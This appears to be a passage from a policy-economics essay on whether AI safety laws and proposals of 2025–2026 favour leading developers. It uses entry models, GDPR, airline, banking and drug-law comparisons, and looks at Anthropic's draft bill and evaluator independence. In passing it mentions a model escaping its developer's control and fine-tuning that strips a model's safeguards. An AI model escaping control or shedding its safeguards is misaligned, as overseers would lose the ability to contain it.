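| 100 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| 400 | 4 | 20 | 20 |
| 2,500 | 1 | 50 | 50 |

In one example, nine firms each have a fixed cost of 100. If a safety rule raises that cost to 400, five of them disappear and the price rises. If the rule raises it to 2,500, only one firm is left, even though the law is the same for everyone and no official has favoured any firm.

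The form of a compliance cost matters as well as its size. If a rule adds 10 to the cost of each unit, eight of the nine firms survive, each making 10 units and so spending 100 on compliance. If each firm had to spend the same 100 as a fixed cost, only six would survive. A tax or fee on each use of an AI model would therefore reduce the number of firms less than an audit that costs every developer the same amount.

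The model also raises a problem for the theory of capture. Firms enter or leave until the remaining ones just cover their costs, so the four survivors make no more profit than the original nine did. An established firm gains only if the rule costs it less than it costs its competitors. Suppose one firm already does the required safety work, so its fixed cost stays at 100 while every other firm's rises to 400. Other firms leave until each remaining firm earns 400 before fixed costs, which gives this firm a profit of 300.

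An AI developer that already tests its models thoroughly would gain from a law that required every developer to do the same. This advantage might be a fair reward for being careful, or the developer might have helped to write its own practices into the law, but the effect on its competitors would be the same in either case.

### What an exemption for small firms changes

Exempting small firms, the obvious remedy, can leave a rule that nobody has to obey. Suppose the rule raises *F* from 100 to 400 only for firms that make more than 8 units. The market then settles at ten firms that each make exactly 8. A firm that grew to its most profitable size would raise its earnings from 160 to 196, but would have to pay 300 for compliance. Customers pay the same price as they would if four firms all obeyed the rule, but get none of its protection.

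A lower exemption limit can be useless to newcomers. Suppose the exemption covers only firms that make 4 units or fewer, and four larger firms already comply. A new small firm would earn about 77, less than its fixed cost of 100, so the four established firms would face no new competition.

Some firms stay small to avoid rules. In France, many labour regulations apply once a company has 50 employees. Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen found in a 2016 study that unusually many companies there have just under 50.

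Firms in the model are identical, which makes the exemption look worse than it might be for AI. If small developers are much less dangerous, exempting them loses little safety. The sudden increase in duties at the threshold remains a problem, because a developer close to it might delay a better model or sell itself to a larger company. A rule could reduce this by adding duties gradually as a developer grows. But Yandle observed that regulators prefer simple, uniform rules, which are easier to enforce and leave fewer chances to make mistakes.

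### Other ways to protect established firms

**Licences** exclude competitors most directly, because operating without one is illegal. Stigler reports that the US government's power to insure banks reduced the entry of new commercial banks by 60%. Long-distance trucking firms also needed certificates. The number of federally licensed carriers fell from about 21,000 in 1944 to 16,000 in 1959, although trucks were carrying far more freight. By the late 1960s, more than 5,000 applicants a year were still trying to enter the industry.

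**Standards** can exclude a competitor by describing how the established firms already work. Yandle's oldest example is a clause in Magna Carta, won by the weavers of London, that required all cloth in the kingdom to have the same dimensions as London cloth. An AI standard requiring developers to be able to withdraw a dangerous model could have a similar effect. Companies that keep their models on their own servers could comply easily, but developers of open-weight models could not. That harm to one kind of developer doesn't show that the requirement is unjustified, since there may be a good safety reason for it.

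**Access to regulators** helps a company influence the details of a rule and prepare for it early. It can also weaken a rule instead of keeping out competitors. The US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people.

**Exemptions from antitrust law** let competitors make agreements that would otherwise be illegal. In 1948 the US Congress allowed railways and trucking companies to set rates together through industry bureaus. AI developers might need an exemption to agree on a common pause or share information about dangerous capabilities. Meetings held for these purposes would also give them an opportunity to agree on prices, or on requirements that a newcomer couldn't satisfy.

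**Liability shields** limit what a company has to pay when it causes harm. In 1957 Congress capped the total liability for a nuclear accident at $560 million, because private companies were unwilling to build reactors without a limit. A cap is worth most to companies with large assets. A startup with $50 million can't pay more than that anyway, so a $1 billion cap doesn't help it, but the same cap could save a giant company many billions. A shield could also exclude competitors if it covered only companies that passed an expensive audit, since customers and investors would avoid companies it didn't cover.

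### Privacy law and the market for web technology

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect on 25 May 2018. It is a useful comparison for AI safety law because it protects the public, applies to large and small companies, and sets fines of up to 4% of worldwide revenue.

In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) studied the vendors that supply websites with advertising, visitor statistics and other services. They scanned more than 27,000 popular websites 14 times in 2018, from just before the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect until December, using a connection that appeared to be in France. One week after the law took effect, the average site had cut its vendors by 15%, from 14.5 to about 12.4, and three quarters of that fall came within days.

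The concentration score is the sum of the squares of each vendor's percentage market share, so a monopoly would score 10,000. The score rose by 17%, from 146 to 171, which means the large vendors had gained share, though the market was still far from a monopoly. In advertising, concentration rose by 25%. Sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's, and then dropped one, kept Google's 99% of the time. Among vendors other than Google and Facebook, concentration fell by 6%.

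Website owners chose Google without a regulator telling them to. They may have thought that a large vendor offered a better product or was less likely to get them into legal trouble. Customers can therefore protect the leading firms without being required to, especially when they are liable for a supplier's mistakes.

By the end of 2018, both the number of vendors and overall concentration had returned to about their earlier levels, though advertising was still 6% more concentrated. Regulators issued no fines in this market until late 2020, so websites may have stopped worrying about the law, and stricter enforcement might have made the effect last. It is also hard to know what would have happened without GDPR, because Johnson and colleagues had no unaffected group of websites for comparison and only one scan from before the deadline. The sudden fall is good evidence of a short-term effect,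 but the slow recovery could have several causes.

### Privacy law and new apps

GDPR may have had a larger effect on mobile apps. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store every quarter from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time the law took effect, and the rate of new releases fell by 47%. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in seven said they had removed an app because of the law's requirements and costs, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch one.

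Researchers at the University of Oxford replied in *The Cost of the GDPR for Apps?* (2022) that Google had been removing old and low-quality apps at the same time. Almost 117,000 apps disappeared from Google's store in one day in March 2018, nearly two months before the GDPR deadline. The number of apps in Apple's store stayed constant between the first two quarters of that year.

The Oxford criticism is strong when applied to the apps that disappeared. Apps from EU developers disappeared at about the same rate as apps from countries such as India and Japan. Janßen and colleagues attribute this to the law's effects outside Europe, but a worldwide purge by Google would produce the same pattern.

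The criticism is less convincing for new apps, because their number also fell by about half in Apple's store. The fall began before the law took effect, which could mean that developers were planning ahead or that the market was already slowing. So GDPR probably discouraged some new apps, but the 47% figure may be too high.

New apps matter because it is hard to predict which will succeed. The number of apps that reached 10,000 installations within a year fell nearly as much as the number of launches, so the missing apps included many that people would have used. Similarly, a rule that stopped ten AI startups that looked unpromising might stop the next serious competitor.

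Carl Benedikt Frey and Giorgio Presidente compared firms with different exposure to EU markets and found that GDPR reduced technology firms' profits by 2.1% but did not reduce their sales. VoxEU's *How data privacy regulation shaped firm performance globally*, which covers an earlier version of that work, reports that the effect on small information technology companies was twice the average, with no significant effect on giants such as Google and Apple. This fits the fixed-cost model, since a giant can spread the same legal work over far more customers.

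Johnson (2023), in *Economic research on privacy regulation*, reports that most studies of GDPR have found harm to firms, including to competition, while some have found real improvements in privacy. Those improvements may justify a small increase in concentration.

### Airlines before 1978

US airline regulation was much more restrictive. From 1938, the Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly between states, on which routes, and at what fares. Stigler wrote in 1971 that the board had not allowed any new major airline since its creation. Between 1950 and 1974, it received 79 applications and granted none. Meanwhile, mergers reduced the original 16 major airlines to about ten.

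The board didn't control airlines that flew only within one state, so their fares give a rough comparison. Pacific Southwest Airlines, in California, charged roughly half as much as the regulated airlines did on eastern routes of similar length. Good weather and busy routes also lowered its costs, so regulation probably didn't cause the whole difference.

Starting in 1978, Congress removed the controls on airline routes and fares. It left safety to the Federal Aviation Administration, a separate agency that continued to certify aircraft and pilots, and flying became safer over the following decades. The Civil Aeronautics Board's power to keep out competitors was evidently not necessary for safety.

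However, many of the new airlines failed or merged after the market opened, and by the mid-2010s four companies carried about 80% of domestic passengers. Removing a barrier lets new firms enter a market but doesn't help them survive.

### New banks after 2008

Americans founded more than 2,000 banks between 1990 and 2008, but only seven between 2009 and 2013. Bankers blamed the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which Congress passed after the financial crisis to make banks safer, and new requirements from the agency that insures deposits.

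Interest rates had also fallen close to zero, so the timing alone makes the case against regulation look stronger than it is. A bank earns much of its income from the difference between the interest it charges borrowers and the interest it pays depositors. Low rates shrink this difference because a bank can't easily pay depositors a rate below zero. The crisis also reduced demand for loans.

Adams and Gramlich (2014), in *Where Are All the New Banks?*, used data from 1976 to 2013 to estimate a model of decisions to found banks. They concluded that at least 75% of the decline in new banks would have happened without any change in regulation. But they say the separate effect of regulation is harder to estimate. If low interest rates were enough to stop nearly everyone from founding a bank, we can't tell from the data how many the new rules would have stopped in better times.

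The Federal Reserve raised its main interest rate above 5% in 2023, yet Americans still founded far fewer than a hundred banks a year. Low rates were therefore not the only obstacle, as the chief economist of the American Bankers Association had argued in InsideSources. The association's members wanted lighter rules, while Adams and Gramlich worked for the Federal Reserve, which regulates banks. The continued shortage could be due to regulation, competition from financial technology companies, or both.

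If few new developers reach the frontier after an AI safety law passes, critics will blame the law, even if the price of chips would have kept others out anyway.

### Rules that opened markets

Regulation can also make it easier to compete. Before 1984, a US company that wanted to sell a cheap copy of a recent drug usually had to prove again that the drug was safe and effective, even after the patent had expired. That year, the Hatch-Waxman Act let companies rely on the original manufacturer's trials if they could show that their copy delivered the same ingredient to the body in the same way. In the model's terms, this greatly reduced *F* for newcomers. Generic drugs filled about 19% of US prescriptions in 1984 and now fill about 90%.

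The law didn't expose patients to unproven medicines, because the proof already existed. In return, established firms had some of their patents extended to make up for time lost waiting for approval. They later found ways to delay competition, including paying generic manufacturers to stay out of the market for a while. Even so, the market became far more open.

The 1956 Bell decree imposed obligations only on the leading firm, AT&T. The company controlled most of the US telephone system, and its research arm, Bell Labs, had invented the transistor. To settle an antitrust case, AT&T agreed to license nearly 8,000 existing patents for free and to stay out of most other businesses.

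In *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (2020), Martin Watzinger and colleagues found that the decree giving other companies free use of AT&T's patents led to a lasting increase in their innovation, but only outside telecommunications. Within telecommunications, the patents were of little use to competitors because AT&T could still shut them out of the market for telephone equipment. If a government made a leading AI developer share its research but left it in control of the chips or the customers, competitors might likewise benefit little.

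### Which cases does AI resemble?

Rules with good motives have both opened and closed markets. The effect depends more on what a newcomer needs that an established firm already has. A new airline needed permission from a board that nearly always refused. A small web vendor needed the trust of customers who were afraid of fines. After 1984, a generic drug manufacturer needed much less, because it could use evidence that someone else had paid for.

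Ordinary AI safety rules resemble GDPR more than the other cases, because compliance costs are partly fixed and business customers may prefer a well-known supplier. A licence to train frontier models would be closer to airline regulation if officials could refuse it because they thought the market already had enough developers. If they could refuse it only on safety grounds, it would be closer to drug approval, which is expensive but doesn't depend on how many companies are already in the market.

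The drug law of 1984 is harder to copy because a generic drug contains the same active ingredient as the original, whereas two AI models of similar ability may behave quite differently. One developer's safety tests are therefore weak evidence of how another's model will behave. A company that adapts an existing open-weight model could perhaps reuse some of the original test results, but it would have to repeat other tests because further training can remove a model's safeguards. Governments could more easily share the tests than the results, for example by paying for a common set that any developer could use.

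Added fixed costs also matter less at the frontier than the model might suggest. If a developer spends $1 billion on training, roughly what GPT-5 may have cost, a $10 million audit raises its fixed costs by 1%. Under the formula, *n* + 1 then falls by about 0.5%, which is unlikely to remove even one firm. The same audit would double the fixed costs of a startup that has $10 million of them, and in a market of such startups *n* + 1 would fall by 29%. The danger is greatest for companies that are too small to compete at the frontier now but might do so later, or might find a much cheaper way to get there.

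These companies also have the least influence over the rules. Stigler found that states with many livestock farmers were slower to license vets, presumably because the farmers were organised and didn't want to pay vets more. Meta can similarly oppose an AI law that threatens its open-weight models. A company that doesn't exist yet has no lobbyists, so it depends on legislators, or on others who share its interests, to consider what the law would cost it.

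## Do the AI laws and proposals of 2025 and 2026 favour the leading developers?

American legislators have so far spared small AI developers most of the cost of safety rules. California, New York and Illinois each impose their main duties only on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The European Union's AI Act has no such revenue threshold, and several proposals in Washington would go much further than any of these laws. A rule that exempts small companies can still help the leading developers, depending on who carries out the checks and how the rule treats a challenger that outgrows the exemption.

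### What the four laws require

*California SB 53* (2025) covers any company that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Renting enough chips for that costs roughly $140 million, if each chip costs $2 an hour and does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second. With each new model, the company must publish a few basic facts, such as the model's release date and intended uses. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days.

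The heavier duties apply only if a company and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. It must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. It must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and regularly tell the state about risks from models it uses internally. Only these large developers face fines. The law counts all revenue, so Meta would qualify even if it earned little from AI, and so would a startup that Google controlled.

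New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 closely follow the same definitions and thresholds, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Illinois' governor signed SB 315 in July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the Illinois law, unlike California's and New York's, requires large developers to have an independent audit every year.

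The EU imposes documentation and copyright duties on every developer of a general-purpose model. Developers of models that pose a "systemic risk" must also test them and manage their risks. The EU presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses such a risk, regardless of how much its developer earns.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculations that trigger the main duties | Over 10²⁶ | Over 10²⁶ | Over 10²⁶ | Over 10²⁵ |
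| Revenue also needed | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | None |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | From 2028 | No |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | No fixed number of days |
| Largest fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

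None of these laws requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the earlier laws as mainly requiring developers to assess their risks and disclose how they manage them. These laws are therefore much less dangerous to competition than the licences that kept new airlines out of the American market.

California's law has no general exemption for open-weight developers, but its wording suits them fairly well. Large developers must explain how they protect "unreleased" model weights, so publishing weights doesn't break the law. They also don't have to be able to withdraw a model later. A startup that adapts somebody else's open model seems to fall outside the law unless its own training uses more than 10²⁶ calculations. The EU exempts open-weight developers from some of the documentation requirements,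 unless their models pose a systemic risk.

Some of the most important challengers would escape all the main duties. DeepSeek's V3 had 37 billion parameters active at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Its training took about 3 × 10²⁴ calculations, by the usual rule of six per active parameter per token, which is less than a third of even the EU's threshold. Exempting such models is good for competition but leaves a gap in safety, since a model trained with little compute can be dangerous too. California's legislators acknowledged this in the act, where they warned that models from smaller companies may one day need legislation of their own.

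### What the laws would cost three developers

No reliable figures exist for the cost of complying with these laws. Suppose the main duties, including an audit, cost $10 million a year and the basic ones cost almost nothing.

| Developer | Yearly revenue | Calculations used in training | Cost of the main duties in the three states | Cost of the main duties in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | $50 billion | 10²⁷ | 0.02% of revenue | 0.02% of revenue |
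| Mid-sized challenger | $600 million | 2 × 10²⁶ | 1.7% of revenue | 1.7% of revenue |
| Open-weight startup | $50 million | 3 × 10²⁵ | None | 20% of revenue |

As a share of revenue, the challenger's burden is more than 80 times the leader's. But at the chip prices above, the challenger would spend about $280 million to train its model, so computing power is a far greater obstacle to it than the law is. The sudden increase in the burden at $500 million is also unlikely to make a company stay small, since crossing that threshold would take about 2% of its revenue.

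The EU column is more worrying, although the $10 million figure is probably too high for a startup, since the EU's code of practice lets smaller companies comply in simpler ways. EU fines can also take a larger share of a small firm's revenue, because the maximum is 3% of revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum therefore exceeds 3% for any company with revenue below €500 million, and reaches 30% for a company with revenue of €50 million.

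SB 53 may add almost nothing to the leading developers' costs. Anthropic endorsed the bill, saying it would formalise practices that Anthropic and many other frontier developers already followed. Startups are exempt, so any advantage the bill gives these companies is over other large developers.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* makes large developers pay a "pro rata share" of the cost of running the law, according to its engrossed text, which predates the signed version. The text doesn't specify whether the shares depend on revenue. If five developers split $5 million equally, each would pay $1 million, which is only 0.002% of the leader's revenue in the table and 0.17% of the challenger's.

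A separate part of SB 53 could help challengers by setting up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster that would widen access to computing power. Limited access to computing power is the larger obstacle for challengers, but the provision takes effect only if the legislature funds it.

### Baker and Amodei

In August 2026 the investor Gavin Baker and Dario Amodei argued publicly about whether regulation concentrates power, according to a report by the news agency ANI in The Tribune. Baker argued that distributing AI's capabilities widely might be a better answer to its risks than concentrating them through regulation. He added that Amodei's warnings could add to pressure for regulation and for restrictions on data centres, which would make AI less likely to bring broad benefits. Baker has a financial interest in lighter restrictions because he manages a fund that invests in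 technology companies, and Amodei has a financial interest in rules that suit Anthropic.

Amodei called this a "false choice". He said that fair institutions can restrain companies and protect individuals, and that legislators can write rules that burden the most advanced developers more than their challengers. He cited California's SB 53 and the earlier SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. Both exempted companies below certain levels of revenue or training. He also said that Anthropic had supported stricter tests for frontier models than for less advanced ones, which could help challengers, including open-weight developers, catch up.

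Amodei then argued that AI tends to concentrate power even without regulation, because training advanced models takes so much computing power. Open-weight models spread some capabilities, but a few developers and hardware companies would still control most of the chips. In response to the complaint about his warnings, he pointed to his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which is about AI's benefits to medicine and biology. He thought the industry's real problem was public distrust, which it should address by delivering benefits people could see instead of relying on optimistic marketing.

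NDTV Profit's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Defends AI Regulation As Shield Against Corporate Monopolies* reports that Amodei also supports testing frontier models before release and open-weight models as they approach the frontier. He supports a proposal by Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, for an oversight body modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that regulates American stockbrokers.

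Amodei is mostly right about existing laws, because SB 53 puts nearly all its duties on companies that are already large. His point about chips is also hard for Baker to answer, since publishing a model doesn't give anyone the $1.4 billion that a training run of 10²⁷ calculations would cost at the prices above.

But an exemption that ends as a challenger approaches the frontier protects the challenger only until it becomes a serious competitor. This matters a great deal if a regulator can then stop the challenger's release, but hardly at all if the new duties are mostly paperwork, as in California. Fixed computing thresholds also cover more companies over time as computing power gets cheaper. If its price halves every two and a half years, a training run that costs $140 million now will cost $35 million in five years. A revenue threshold protects small companies for longer, unless inflation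 and market growth erode that protection too.

### Rules to slow the frontier

Amodei's later proposals are much stricter than SB 53. In September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, asked companies to accept evaluators with the access of an employee. He also wanted developers in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments to seek similar agreements with authoritarian states. In November he added five principles for legislation. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that they would apply only to frontier companies:

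- Developers would assess risks before training or internally using a new frontier model, not only before selling it.
- Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models, and regulators could block training, internal use or release.
- Every frontier company would have embedded evaluators, much as large banks have resident supervisors.
- Developers would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build its successors, except for safety work.
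- An agency would set capability thresholds and block models that crossed them without matching improvements in safety.

The waiting period's effect on competition would depend on what "much more capable" means. Suppose the wait is 75 days and the leader finishes a model 49 days before its closest rival finishes an equally good one. If the wait applies only to a model that advances the whole industry's frontier, the rival can use its model for research on day 49, 26 days before the leader can do the same on day 75. If every company must wait whenever it greatly improves on its own previous model, the rival has to wait until day 124, and the leader keeps its 49-day lead.

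Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) says that Anthropic's voluntary 14-day rule covers new models that advance the frontier, which is closer to the first version. That version would narrow leads, but it would also reward a company for letting another go first.

The power to block models could do more harm to open-weight developers. An agency might reasonably require safeguards against misuse once a model is good enough at hacking or biology, but an open-weight developer may never meet that requirement, because users can remove the safeguards. Open-weight developers would reach that level about four months after the leaders and might have to stop there, which would leave the leaders without free competitors above it.

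Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, notes that the proposed law would bind only American laboratories and that Chinese open-weight models can be up to 30 times cheaper. On its own, the law would shrink the American leaders' advantage and spread power more widely between countries. But Amodei also wants to restrict chip exports to China and Chinese remote use of foreign data centres, which would hold back the leaders' Chinese competitors. Anthropic has accused Alibaba of copying Claude's abilities by querying it on a huge scale, and some AI researchers suspect that Anthropic's real aim is a ban on open-weight Chinese models.

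An industry-funded body like the one Hassabis proposes would have more expertise than most government agencies, but the firms that paid for it might shape its rules. FINRA answers to a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, and reserves board seats for small and mid-sized firms. Even so, its membership fell from about 5,000 firms in 2007 to about 3,300 in 2023. The financial crisis and the move to online trading probably explain much of this decline, so the decline is only weak evidence that FINRA's rules pushed small firms out. An AI body would start with far fewer members, and three or four of them could easily provide most of its money.

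In 2025 OpenAI proposed that any federal requirements should be entirely voluntary, according to Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025), in *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium*. By June 2026 it had published its own framework for national rules. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that this framework specified the pre-emption of state laws (federal law overriding them) much more fully than thresholds, measurements or assessors. Without those details, it is impossible to tell which developers the framework would have burdened most. On 9 September OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules and endorsed four pending California bills, as Malone News' *What the AI Panic Is Actually About* reports.

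Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee for each company. The accord is voluntary, so it can't legally exclude anyone, but it could still favour its signatories if government buyers or insurers came to treat a signature as proof of safety, as many websites treated Google as the safe choice under European privacy law.

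The proposal least favourable to the leaders is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that it would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI. Rivals would catch up once the leaders reached the legal limit on capability. A company four months behind would reach it about four months later if it kept its pace. The leaders would keep their customers and data centres, but these matter much less to world power if nobody is allowed to build superintelligence. The ban would need to be enforced abroad, however, or a foreign developer could take the lead.

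### Anthropic's draft bill

In October Politico revealed that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress a draft federal bill. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* summarises the bill. Developers would test their models, publish the findings and pay independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. Even then, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, and no other agency could suspend the model.

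A critic quoted by Hot Air objects that the bill defines frontier models as those trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, about 1% of what today's best models use. By itself, that threshold would cover a company that had spent only $14 million on a training run. But Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the framework on which the company based the bill, covers only developers that also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development. The critic is right if the bill omits this second condition, but if the bill keeps it, the low computing threshold makes little difference to startups.

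Many safety advocates attacked the bill for the opposite reason, that it was too weak. Mowshowitz collects their comments in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. Nathan Calvin said the bill would leave people less protected than existing law does, because it appears to stop states from suspending dangerous models while making it very hard for the federal government to do so. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thought the bill fairly reasonable but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte had introduced in the summer. That act gives officials much more power to write rules and order emergency shutdowns.

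Eight states are suing OpenAI and want a court to stop it testing advanced models until it has adequate safeguards. A federal law that pre-empted the states' power to seek such orders would protect every frontier developer from such suits. It would also replace several sets of reports and audits with one, which would save the leader in the table almost nothing as a share of revenue but could save the mid-sized challenger 1% or more. Pre-emption could therefore benefit mid-sized developers as well as the largest. If the single federal standard is weak, the harm would fall mainly on the public.

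Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* reprints a defence by Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government. Cimino said that the draft took its risk threshold from California law, that Anthropic would revise the language on pre-emption, and that the power to halt a model needed safeguards against abuse. Amodei went further in his November essay. According to Diario TI, he now wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he opposes any shield from civil liability.

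The draft seems aimed more at limiting the government's power over Anthropic than at shutting out its competitors. Most of those limits would also protect other developers. The draft is still a form of industry influence, but it doesn't widen the leader's advantage over its rivals.

### Would coordinated pacing be a cartel?

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and damaging startups. A few weeks later, a leaked draft of a presidential order against state AI laws used almost the same words. *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI* quotes its claim that proponents of "a fear-based regulatory capture strategy" had incited laws such as California's. Sacks is a venture capitalist whose firm invests in startups, so he also had an interest in the dispute.

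The charge doesn't fit SB 53 well, since the law exempts nearly all startups. His later charge of a cartel raises a more serious question about agreements between leading developers. In a cartel, competitors agree to limit what they sell so that they can all charge more. If the leading AI companies agreed to release better models more slowly, customers would wait longer and each company could earn more from its existing models. The agreement would be the same whether the companies wanted time for safety work or higher profits.

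Such agreements risk violating American antitrust law even when they concern safety. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the largest American carmakers of conspiring to delay devices that reduced pollution. The companies had presented their arrangement as cooperation on research, including shared patents. They settled the case and promised not to restrain competition in that way again. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required.

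Amodei acknowledges in his September essay that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. A statute avoids most of the difficulty, because companies that obey the same law haven't made an agreement with one another. They are also allowed to lobby for it together. The Supreme Court ruled in 1961 that railways had not broken antitrust law by campaigning jointly for rules that hurt truckers, even though the railways wanted to destroy the truckers' business.

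Antitrust law can therefore do little about a statute that protects the leaders, so the statute's own terms have to prevent that protection. A cartel must restrain outsiders as well as its members, or outsiders will take the business that members give up. A pause that bound only five leaders would thus help challengers catch up. If it also blocked each challenger that reached the leaders' level, it would have the same effect as a cartel, even if nobody intended that.

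In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting the industry police itself. He points out that Anthropic was ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive proposed slowing everyone down. A leading company gains if every developer stops where it is, but it also has the most to lose from a rule that applies only to the leader.

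### Are the evaluators independent?

Stricter laws would give a lot of influence to the organisations that inspect AI companies. The American Conservative's essay on an AI cartel and Hot Air's commentary both object that many of these organisations have ties to Anthropic. The American Conservative reports that METR received some of its money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation co-founded by Holden Karnofsky. Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, who is Dario Amodei's sister. METR says it takes no money from AI companies. Anthropic has also hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator, for $1 billion over five years.

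Ties like these could make an evaluator too lenient towards Anthropic or too harsh towards its competitors. Harshness would matter most if the government assigned METR to a rival laboratory, but the draft bill would let each company choose its own evaluator, so OpenAI or a startup could avoid one it distrusted. That freedom makes leniency the greater danger. Bullock warns that without government licences, evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome inspection. Cimino says Anthropic is looking for ways to prevent such "evaluator shopping".

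To keep auditors honest, the engrossed text of the Illinois bill bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and bars the developer from making payment depend on the result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor. An auditor that earned $200 million a year from one client, as Accenture will on average from Anthropic, would have a reason to keep that client happy. Accountants had the same problem in 2000, when Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million from auditing the energy company Enron and slightly more from advising it. Enron collapsed the following year after hiding its debts, and Congress then barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit.

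Few people outside the leading laboratories understand frontier models well enough to inspect them, so some ties between inspectors and developers are almost unavoidable. There is better evidence that these ties exist than that anyone has abused them. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR has published criticism of how Anthropic assesses its own risks, although METR agreed that the risk was low.

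### What the companies have lobbied for

The largest AI companies have mostly not supported safety laws, although they would be expected to if those laws mainly protected them. Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed SB 1047, California's stricter bill of 2024. Anthropic asked for amendments and then said that the revised bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. In 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, while the US Chamber of Commerce sent Congress a letter supporting the ban on behalf of hundreds of businesses, as Brennan and colleagues report.

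Anthropic is the main exception among the leaders. *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) lists the company's support for SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. But in 2025 Anthropic raised concerns about unclear definitions in an earlier version of the RAISE Act, and a year later its own draft bill would have overridden much of what all three states had passed. In his reply to Calvin, which Mowshowitz reprints, Amodei says that Anthropic argued for a stronger SB 53 than the one that passed, when supporting regulation was politically risky.

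Meta has the clearest commercial reason to fear these rules, given its history of open-weight models, and it has spent the most. In 2024, Meta reported spending about $24 million on federal lobbying, though that covered many subjects besides AI. OpenAI reported $1.8 million and Anthropic $0.7 million. According to a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Meta later put $65 million into the 2026 midterm elections as part of its AI campaign and then, unusually, took back $25 million.

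Other money has gone to both sides. Leading the Future, a political group that favours light regulation, started in 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. These totals suggest that investors and most large companies expected strict rules to cost them more than they would gain from any protection from competitors.

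Research on industry influence supports this. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts on AI policy, who worried mainly that companies would obtain weak regulation, no regulation, or rules that put some goals far above others. Fifteen mentioned companies' power to set the agenda, 13 mentioned lobbying and other advocacy, and ten mentioned influence over academic research. The interviews don't measure how often any of this happened, and they predate all the American laws discussed here.

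Brennan and colleagues describe how a company can support regulation and weaken it at the same time. Several technology companies began to say they favoured regulation when they faced calls to ban police use of facial recognition. Washington State then passed a law, with Microsoft's support, under which audits were optional. In 2025, Brennan and colleagues feared that the AI industry would write a similarly mild federal standard and use it to block stricter state laws. Anthropic's draft bill partly confirms this fear, though it is stricter than the transparency rules they had in mind.

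Large companies have even defended some of their competitors. The AI Daily Brief reports that nearly every major technology company signed an open letter in 2026 urging the Trump administration to protect open-source AI. Many of them sell chips or computing power, or build products on open-source models, so they gain when these models spread. Large technology companies therefore don't all have the same interest in AI regulation. A chip maker wants many customers, and only a developer with a leading closed model profits much from having few rivals.

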